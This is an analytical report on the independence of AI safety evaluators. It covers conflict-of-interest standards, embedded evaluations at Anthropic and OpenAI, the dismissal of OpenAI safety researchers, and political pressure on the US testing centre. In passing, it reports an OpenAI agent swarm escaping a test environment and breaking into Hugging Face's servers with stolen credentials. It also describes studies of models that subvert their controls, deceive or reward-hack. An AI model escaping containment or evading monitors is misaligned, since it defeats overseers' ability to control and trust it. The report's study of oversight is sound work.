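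**Past and future employers.** His complaint that AEF-1 has no look-back period is correct. The word "simultaneously" leaves out anyone who resigned from the company last month or will join it next month. Besides the job talks, he gives two examples. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to the published safety documentation for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. That report evaluated OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job.

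METR's progress report confirms that Cunningham, its new senior economist, was "most recently a data scientist at OpenAI". METR announced this connection openly, in a document for its supporters, about six months before the risk report came out. PNAS's rule would also have required METR to disclose it in the risk report itself, where the people relying on the findings would see it.

The three cases are not equally worrying. Cunningham's past job gives him useful knowledge, and if he has sold any OpenAI shares he held, he has little to gain from a favorable report. Hewitt's case is somewhat worse because he had contributed to the company's own account of the model he later evaluated, so a critical report would have been awkward for him and a favorable one convenient. The evaluator in talks with Anthropic had an interest in pleasing it while doing the work. Disclosure is a weak remedy for that,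 and recusal would have been easy if METR had someone else who could do the evaluation.

**Competitors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman also reads the text correctly here. Clause 2.2 concerns only the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaching it, but Clause 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose the stake. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators have a similar gap, because they rule out equity in "the company they're evaluating" and do not mention its rivals.

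His example is Goodfire, an assessor of OpenAI that Anthropic invested in. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. The cardiologists' rule would let Goodfire contribute evidence while others drew the conclusions.

Besides the risk of a harsh verdict on OpenAI, such an arrangement could expose its confidential material. Embedded assessors see that material, and an investor with influence over Goodfire might want access to it. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic has such influence. But the possibility gives OpenAI its own reason to want a firm rule, which may make this gap easier to close than the others.

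The Forum has already partly closed this gap. Its September letter says that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", and the plural covers competitors as well as the company under evaluation. It is unclear whether a minority investment counts as ownership. The letter has no force unless companies write its terms into their contracts, but it shows that the Forum's thinking had changed since AEF-1.

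Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The quoted clauses don't rule this out. A shareholder who funds an evaluator is not the company itself, so clause 2.2 doesn't apply, and clause 2.4 applies only if the evaluator considers a donor's holdings one of its own potential conflicts of interest.

A rule requiring evaluators to disclose donors' AI shares would need a threshold. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, anyone with a pension fund may come to own a small stake in it, and a list of every such donor would be useless to readers. An evaluator could instead ask each large donor whether AI shares make up more than, say, a tenth of their wealth, and publish the answer. Some donors would refuse to answer, and the evaluator would have to decide whether it could do without their money.

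**Future access.** Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with a company's power to refuse the next evaluation. This seems to be his most important criticism, and it follows from the standard's design. AEF-1 tests whether one evaluation met certain conditions, so it does not address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next one.

The Forum's letter goes further, calling for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. But a company that doesn't invite an evaluator back can always say it preferred someone else's expertise, and that would be hard to disprove.

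In one case in 2026, an evaluator criticised a developer without losing its access, which is a little reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, but METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. By mid-August, METR staff were working inside Anthropic with far more access than before. However, METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning and had not told it to withdraw a product.

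### Shared donors and shared staff

In his first essay, from November 2026, Bak-Coleman makes a broader charge against the Forum's twelve member organisations. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among all three, with much of the money coming from effective altruism. He makes a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and does not accuse any evaluator of changing a finding. He asks whether the public can be expected to trust such a network, or whether its members have "manufactured the appearance of independence".

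He describes several kinds of ties. Page Hedley advised OpenAI, worked at a research centre with effective altruist funding and directed AI grants at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight. That career links an evaluator to a company and to a funder. Rajiv Dattani is a METR board member and was a founding adviser to Transluce. His roles link two evaluators but give no AI company influence over either.

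Ties between evaluators still matter, because the Forum recommends using several organisations with differing viewpoints. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of unsafe models. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of unsafe models (0.2 × 0.2). If they share funders, training and assumptions so completely that they always make the same mistakes, both will miss the same 20%, and the second evaluation adds nothing. Real evaluators must fall somewhere in between, and their agreement is weaker evidence the more they have in common.

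After the first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which led him to write the second. He also expected to hear that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former company employees had sold theirs. He considers both answers irrelevant because his concern is the structure and how it looks.

He dismisses the reply about employees too quickly. A diagram exaggerates the problem if it still links someone to a company after they have sold their shares in it. His argument about the donors is stronger. A charity that holds shares in an AI company has more to give away when their price rises, so the evaluators it supports stand to benefit from good news about the company. Donating the shares removes the donor's personal profit but leaves this incentive in place.

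Evaluators can also point to their published work as evidence of independence, such as METR's criticism in May. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to add the second finding. METR has also been frank about its social ties, and even Gyges, who thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, praises its candour.

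University researchers, an obvious alternative to the evaluators in this network, draw on some of the same money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, for instance, had support from American public agencies, Schmidt Sciences and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and one of its authors held a Microsoft fellowship. Such mixed funding is less concerning than reliance on a single donor. It also suggests that a rule against any funding linked to technology wealth would leave very few evaluators.

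### Which parts matter most

Adan and colleagues found a control gap in the African projects between designing an evaluation and controlling the resources it runs on, and this gap offers one way to rank the parts. When they looked for the same gap among the ten institutes in the network's three published joint exercises, they found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

The right remedy depends on this distinction. An evaluator with plenty of free computing credits but no say over the tests would gain nothing from more credits. An evaluator that designs excellent tests but could lose access to the model next month needs a more secure right of access.

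Their test of independence is whether an evaluator can choose what to evaluate without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and test aggressively without risking its access. METR's position at Anthropic is weak on at least the first three, because Anthropic had to agree to the work, could redact the evidence and decides whether METR may return. Gyges makes the same complaint more bluntly, writing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

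None of the four abilities concerns shares, friendships or donors, partly because Adan and colleagues set out to study infrastructure. Their work therefore can't show that personal ties matter less, but there is a practical reason to rank them lower. An evaluator can deal with most personal ties itself, by recusing a colleague or refusing a gift, whereas it cannot give itself access, remove a company's right to redact or guarantee that it will be invited back.

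The Forum could therefore quickly fix much of AEF-1 by adding a four-year look-back, a question about job talks, a ban on control by competitors and a threshold for donors' holdings. These changes would address most of the problems Bak-Coleman found. Evaluators would still fear losing access, because only the company, or a law that binds it, can guarantee that they will be allowed back.

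## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In September 2026 several AI companies promised to embed outside evaluators, who would get more access than before. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period, sees internal material and then reports to the public. These evaluators work at the company's invitation, unlike the resident inspectors whom nuclear regulators station at power plants by law.

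### How the pledges arose

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials to get information for a task. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, places the break-in at the start of a public dispute over a series of incidents with rogue agents.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Apollo Research and others had already argued that testing a model just before its release is too late, and the incident strengthened their case.

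Anthropic was the first to commit to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding in posts that month. According to Anthropic, companies that signed a voluntary White House accord pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is easier to keep than Altman's, because a company can partner with an evaluator without showing it much.

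### The five conditions in the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators are independent of AI companies, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
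2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to narrow and temporary redactions, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
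5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition is much more specific than "employee-like access", which could mean the access a new recruit gets. Its standard is the access given to senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and it includes candid one-on-one conversations with employees. However, the fourth condition protects only evaluators, not the employees who speak candidly to them. This gap became important at OpenAI within weeks.

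Some of the signatories run or work for organisations, including Transluce and METR, that stood to gain from embedding. Hinton and Russell had no such obvious interest. The evaluators also had relevant experience, since they knew which kinds of access companies had refused them.

### METR at Anthropic

Just before the pledges, METR still relied mostly on information Anthropic chose to share. On 1 September, METR (2026) summarised its check of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and METR had run a small number of its own tests over 10 business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

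METR had by then begun a much closer examination of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took a little over half a year of one person's work. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

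Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But the announcement came nine weeks into the assessment, only two weeks before it ended. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is therefore a poor test of what employee-like access can achieve.

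METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks with clear answers and may not hold for messier work. METR called the uncertainty high and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

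The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison would understate Anthropic's progress.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this number. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

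METR disagreed with Anthropic about how the company described its speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version as giving a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but admitting that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

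Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to the threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have known this. This case is the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can tell the public something that ordinary testing would miss. METR's review of the report still agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe had been low.

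Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence about risk, and METR says some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Outsiders can debate the benchmark estimates, which are public, but not most of the evidence about risk.

This was worse than METR's earlier experience. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since competitors would learn more from how Anthropic speeds up its research than from how it guards against misbehaving agents. A redaction right may therefore do much more harm in some assessments than in others.

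Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the November report still led many people to expect faster progress, and that a naive extrapolation put AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away. These readers evidently relied on METR's reputation, because its published evidence was not enough to persuade them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

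Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know where a company's records are incomplete. In October 2026, OpenAI's staff had reason to wonder how much they could safely say.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

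OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan reported that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a separate account of each case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and he added that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along.

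Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans, so that developers can monitor it. According to the letter, he checked in with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, not dealings with outsiders. She had access to the email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove her access, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes, according to the letter. All three denied leaking to the press.

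The public evidence does not settle who is right. The main factual dispute is whether OpenAI's rules were clear when the researchers acted. If they were, OpenAI had good reason to enforce them, since it had just let outsiders investigate a security breach. If the company was still writing them, as the letter suggests, Korbak could have followed the old practice in good faith and still broken a rule that his managers thought obvious. OpenAI could clear up much of the dispute by publishing the policies as they stood in August, without discussing anyone's conduct.

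The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right about all three. An engineer who doesn't know why OpenAI fired Korbak will probably tell METR less than the rules allow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

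The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep Altman's promise on access. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to give auditors a much narrower role.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November, it announced a pilot with four assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have quite different jobs.

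Apollo Research sent the largest team whose size is public. Six of its staff are to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would notice it. If all six work full time, the project will involve nearly four times as much work as METR's assessment at Anthropic.

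METR is to look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Goodfire's role looks least like outside oversight. It will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's reported attempt to buy it still makes their relationship unusual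 for an assessor and its client.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the conditions under which such evaluators work. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

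Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic. Transluce does not mention any requirement that OpenAI explain a rejection.

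Transluce may request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

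Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results, even alarming ones, about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The July break-in happened during testing, before any public release, and concern about that stage was a large part of the case for embedding evaluators.

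OpenAI's board committee receives the complete, unredacted findings. This is a real safeguard, and it meets the Forum's condition that evaluators can report to the board unfiltered. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and readers cannot see whether it acted on the findings.

Transluce also has a reason to please OpenAI. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for its second. It has been open about the plan, and a poorly done report could damage its reputation. But as with any evaluator that hopes to return, an adverse finding could make it harder to do so.

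Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo can see the gap in the records, it can publish the finding. If its agreed access doesn't cover those records, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

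A sensible reason for such a rule is that employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. After the October dismissals, a clear procedure may also protect employees who follow it, which is part of what the three researchers had asked for. But the employees most worth hearing may be those who would speak only if the company did not know.

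### The two arrangements compared

| Point | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot (Transluce's terms unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data, but no unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Pay | None, apart from free tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Staff approval | Anthropic's general rule excludes evaluators with equity in it | OpenAI approves each person |
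| Choice of questions | METR examined research acceleration and reviewed part of a company report | An agreed topic; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Interviews | About 15 | Apollo: approved employees; others only once OpenAI is involved |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
| Publication | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk | Nothing about internal-only models |
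| Appeal | None in METR's redaction summary | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

Anthropic's arrangement looks better for publication, since METR could at least give its overall judgement of the company's risks. OpenAI's has a clearer way to resolve disputes, and the full findings go to people with formal responsibility for safety. The comparison is uneven because METR has finished its work at Anthropic, while most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's pilot comes from announcements. OpenAI may request few redactions in practice, and Anthropic's terms may also have looked generous before the company applied them.

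### The complaint about "employee-like" access

Critics quickly compared the pilot with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

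Two of the assessors largely agree with her. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The article, from 4 December, also reports a newer complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definitive result.

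OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

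The claim about standards is only partly right. The industry had not agreed on a standard, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and Altman had set a standard himself in September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small. Giving four organisations access to its code and training data at once would be a real security risk, and one of the four has a competitor among its investors. OpenAI could also learn from a six-week trial before committing to more. But these are reasons to introduce access gradually, which Altman could have promised to do.

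Good oversight requires both employee-level access and freedom to publish. Ordinary employees see a great deal but can publish very little of it, so that access alone would not be enough. The assessors have more freedom to publish than employees but less access.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how little bargaining power evaluators have. Several people at Transluce, including its chief executive, had signed the Forum's letter demanding highly privileged access. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced an agreement that gave it much less. It may well have been right to accept, since it should learn more in six weeks inside OpenAI than in six weeks outside. But if every evaluator reasons this way, companies have little need to improve their offers.

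### What reporting one's own restrictions can repair

METR, Apollo and Transluce all kept the right to tell the public how the company had limited them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. These rights address some problems with embedding much better than others.

These disclosures are most useful for preventing false reassurance. If an evaluator says nothing about a model's training, readers may assume that it looked and found nothing wrong. Transluce's list of declined requests would show them that Transluce never saw the training records. Readers can also compare reports over time, such as METR's statements in spring and November, and notice when a company starts to redact more.

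A company may refuse fewer requests if it knows that each refusal will be published. The Belfer Center's study suggests that this pressure is weak, since companies seldom responded adequately in public even to significant risks, and a refused request is less embarrassing than a dangerous model.

METR's November report discloses a restriction, but readers still cannot check the missing evidence, so they have to decide whether to trust METR's judgement. This makes METR's independence more important, and makes it more relevant that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. If the evidence were complete, a sceptic could ignore those talks and examine the argument.

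A statement that restrictions affected the conclusions also doesn't show readers how serious the undisclosed findings are. Transluce, for example, could publish much the same sentence about its report's limits whether it had found a serious danger in an internal-only model or only a minor flaw in one of OpenAI's tests. Readers will sometimes miss a warning if they assume the best, but assuming the worst is unfair to a company with ordinary trade secrets.

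Evaluators can also report only the limits they know about. Transluce can list the documents it requested, but not a document it was never told about. Talking to employees and reading internal messages help evaluators discover what to ask for, so restrictions on these are especially harmful. Evaluators then know of less to request, which shortens the list of declined requests and makes their access look better than it was.

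Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. OpenAI could let an assessor announce that it had raised a serious concern with the board committee, and when, without describing the concern. OpenAI could then publish the date of the committee's reply. Neither statement would reveal a trade secret, and the public could see whether the committee had answered a serious warning.

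## Government institutes and regulators: independence from companies and from politicians

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. A government can pay its own testers and pass a law that entitles them to see the models. But those testers then work for politicians, and a minister may want a company to do well or badly for reasons unrelated to safety. A public institute therefore needs independence from politicians as well as from companies.

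### Pressure from politicians

Closeness to politicians often helps a government institute. Britain's government was the first to get frontier companies to agree to testing before release, and it succeeded because the prime minister asked. According to TIME, Rishi Sunak made the request to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023. A testing institute without political connections might have waited years for the same agreement. Ministers can also provide money and classified information, and they can turn an institute's findings into binding rules.

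Politicians can withdraw a government institute's funding, replace its director or stop a report. If one minister holds all of these powers, the institute has much the same problem as an evaluator that relies on one company's goodwill.

Political pressure on an evaluator is harder for readers to correct for than pressure from a company. An evaluator that hopes a company will invite it back has a reason to be lenient, so readers can discount its favourable findings. A politician may want the evaluator to be lenient with a company that is building data centres and harsh with one that has refused a military contract. Readers who don't know which companies politicians favour can't tell which way to adjust.

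Companies can also influence an institute through the politicians who oversee it. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* refers to a widespread view that leading technology executives can delay or approve White House directives. If that is right, moving testers closer to the president could expose them to more industry influence.

The United States, Britain and the EU have made quite different choices about who can put pressure on their testers.

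| Point | US: CAISSI | UK: AI Security Institute | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over AI companies | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines |
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act |
| Control of publication | Administration officials stopped public reports in June 2026 | The institute withholds many results for security and commercial reasons | The Commission, subject to confidentiality rules |
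| Appointment and removal of leaders | The Commerce Department; three heads in 2026, one of them acting | The government department it belongs to | The Commission |
| Staff conflict rules | Federal criminal law and ethics regulations | Civil service rules | EU staff regulations |

### The American centre

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it within the standards agency NIST. The institute had no power to compel companies to share their models, but in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. Two months later, Biden directed it in a memorandum to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on classified evaluations, so its job already included some secret work before the change of president.

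In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the change moved the emphasis away from safety. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. These two jobs can conflict. A tester who finds a serious flaw in an American model just before its release has done the evaluation well but has not enhanced innovation, at least in the short run.

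By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The centre had three directors in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. He held the job for four days. The administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction. At the time, the administration was openly in dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Pete Hegseth, who runs the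 Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

A recent job at Anthropic is a conflict of interest for someone who will oversee tests of Anthropic's models. But the department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, and it could have asked him to stay out of decisions about the company. The timing fits a political objection better than an ethical one, though the department's brief explanation is consistent with both.

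His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November. An acting head who also runs another agency is poorly placed to fight for an unwelcome report.

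In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's reporting, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. They were worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing privately. In November, ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing.

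Security is a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but a weaker reason to withhold everything. The British and American institutes had earlier reported that testers could routinely get around Claude's safeguards, without needing to publish instructions for doing so. The centre could publish which models it tested, when, and how worried it was.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the pause and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Much of his case was commercial. He praised the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and said that its work helped American companies compete. Such reports are valuable, but any American government would welcome them, so a damaging report on an American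 model in the week of its release would be a tougher test of the centre's independence.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, companies may let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it does not mention CAISI. Agencies may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its result without the public ever seeing it.

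An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The White House dropped it after the industry complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). As with the drafts of the EU's code of practice, this suggests capture but doesn't prove it. If companies allow the full 30 days, testers would also have far longer than the week or less that some got with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

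**Export controls on Anthropic.** Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that ten days after Trump signed an order making testing voluntary, his government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. The White House said it had first threatened the controls after learning that an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that Anthropic had failed to appreciate "ideological differences". The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans, according to Сизов's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026).

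The American government has no legal right to test AI companies' models, but it can stop a company from selling them. The same department holds that power and employs the testers, so the agreements on access are less voluntary than they look, at least for a company in political trouble. This arrangement also damages the centre's credibility, because after June 2026 readers could see a harsh report on Anthropic as part of a feud, or a mild one as part of a settlement.

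### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If that account is right, Cairncross was already involved in running the centre when he helped to stop its reports. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

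Supporters of the arrangement think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which an agency with about $10 million a year badly needs. A White House official also said coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem. This is plausible, since the NSA, the Treasury and the cyber director all have a role under the June order, and testers in a distant office could easily learn of decisions only after they were made. Findings are also more likely to have an effect if the people who read them can act on them.

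Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on risks as serious as biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered findings, but outsiders have no reports to read, so they couldn't tell if someone had.

The informality seems the worst part of the arrangement. If Congress moved the centre to the White House by law, it could specify who directs the centre, what the centre must publish and who answers for its decisions. Under an informal arrangement, a White House official could suggest softer wording by phone and leave no record. The centre could have the money and the attention without this risk if it had to publish a summary of each test by a fixed date and anyone who wanted a change had to ask in writing.

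OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, since a company with safe models benefits from strict testing. OpenAI may also prefer a well-funded tester with no powers to a regulator that could fine it. Whatever the motive, if the lobbying increases the centre's budget, the centre will have another tie to a company it tests.

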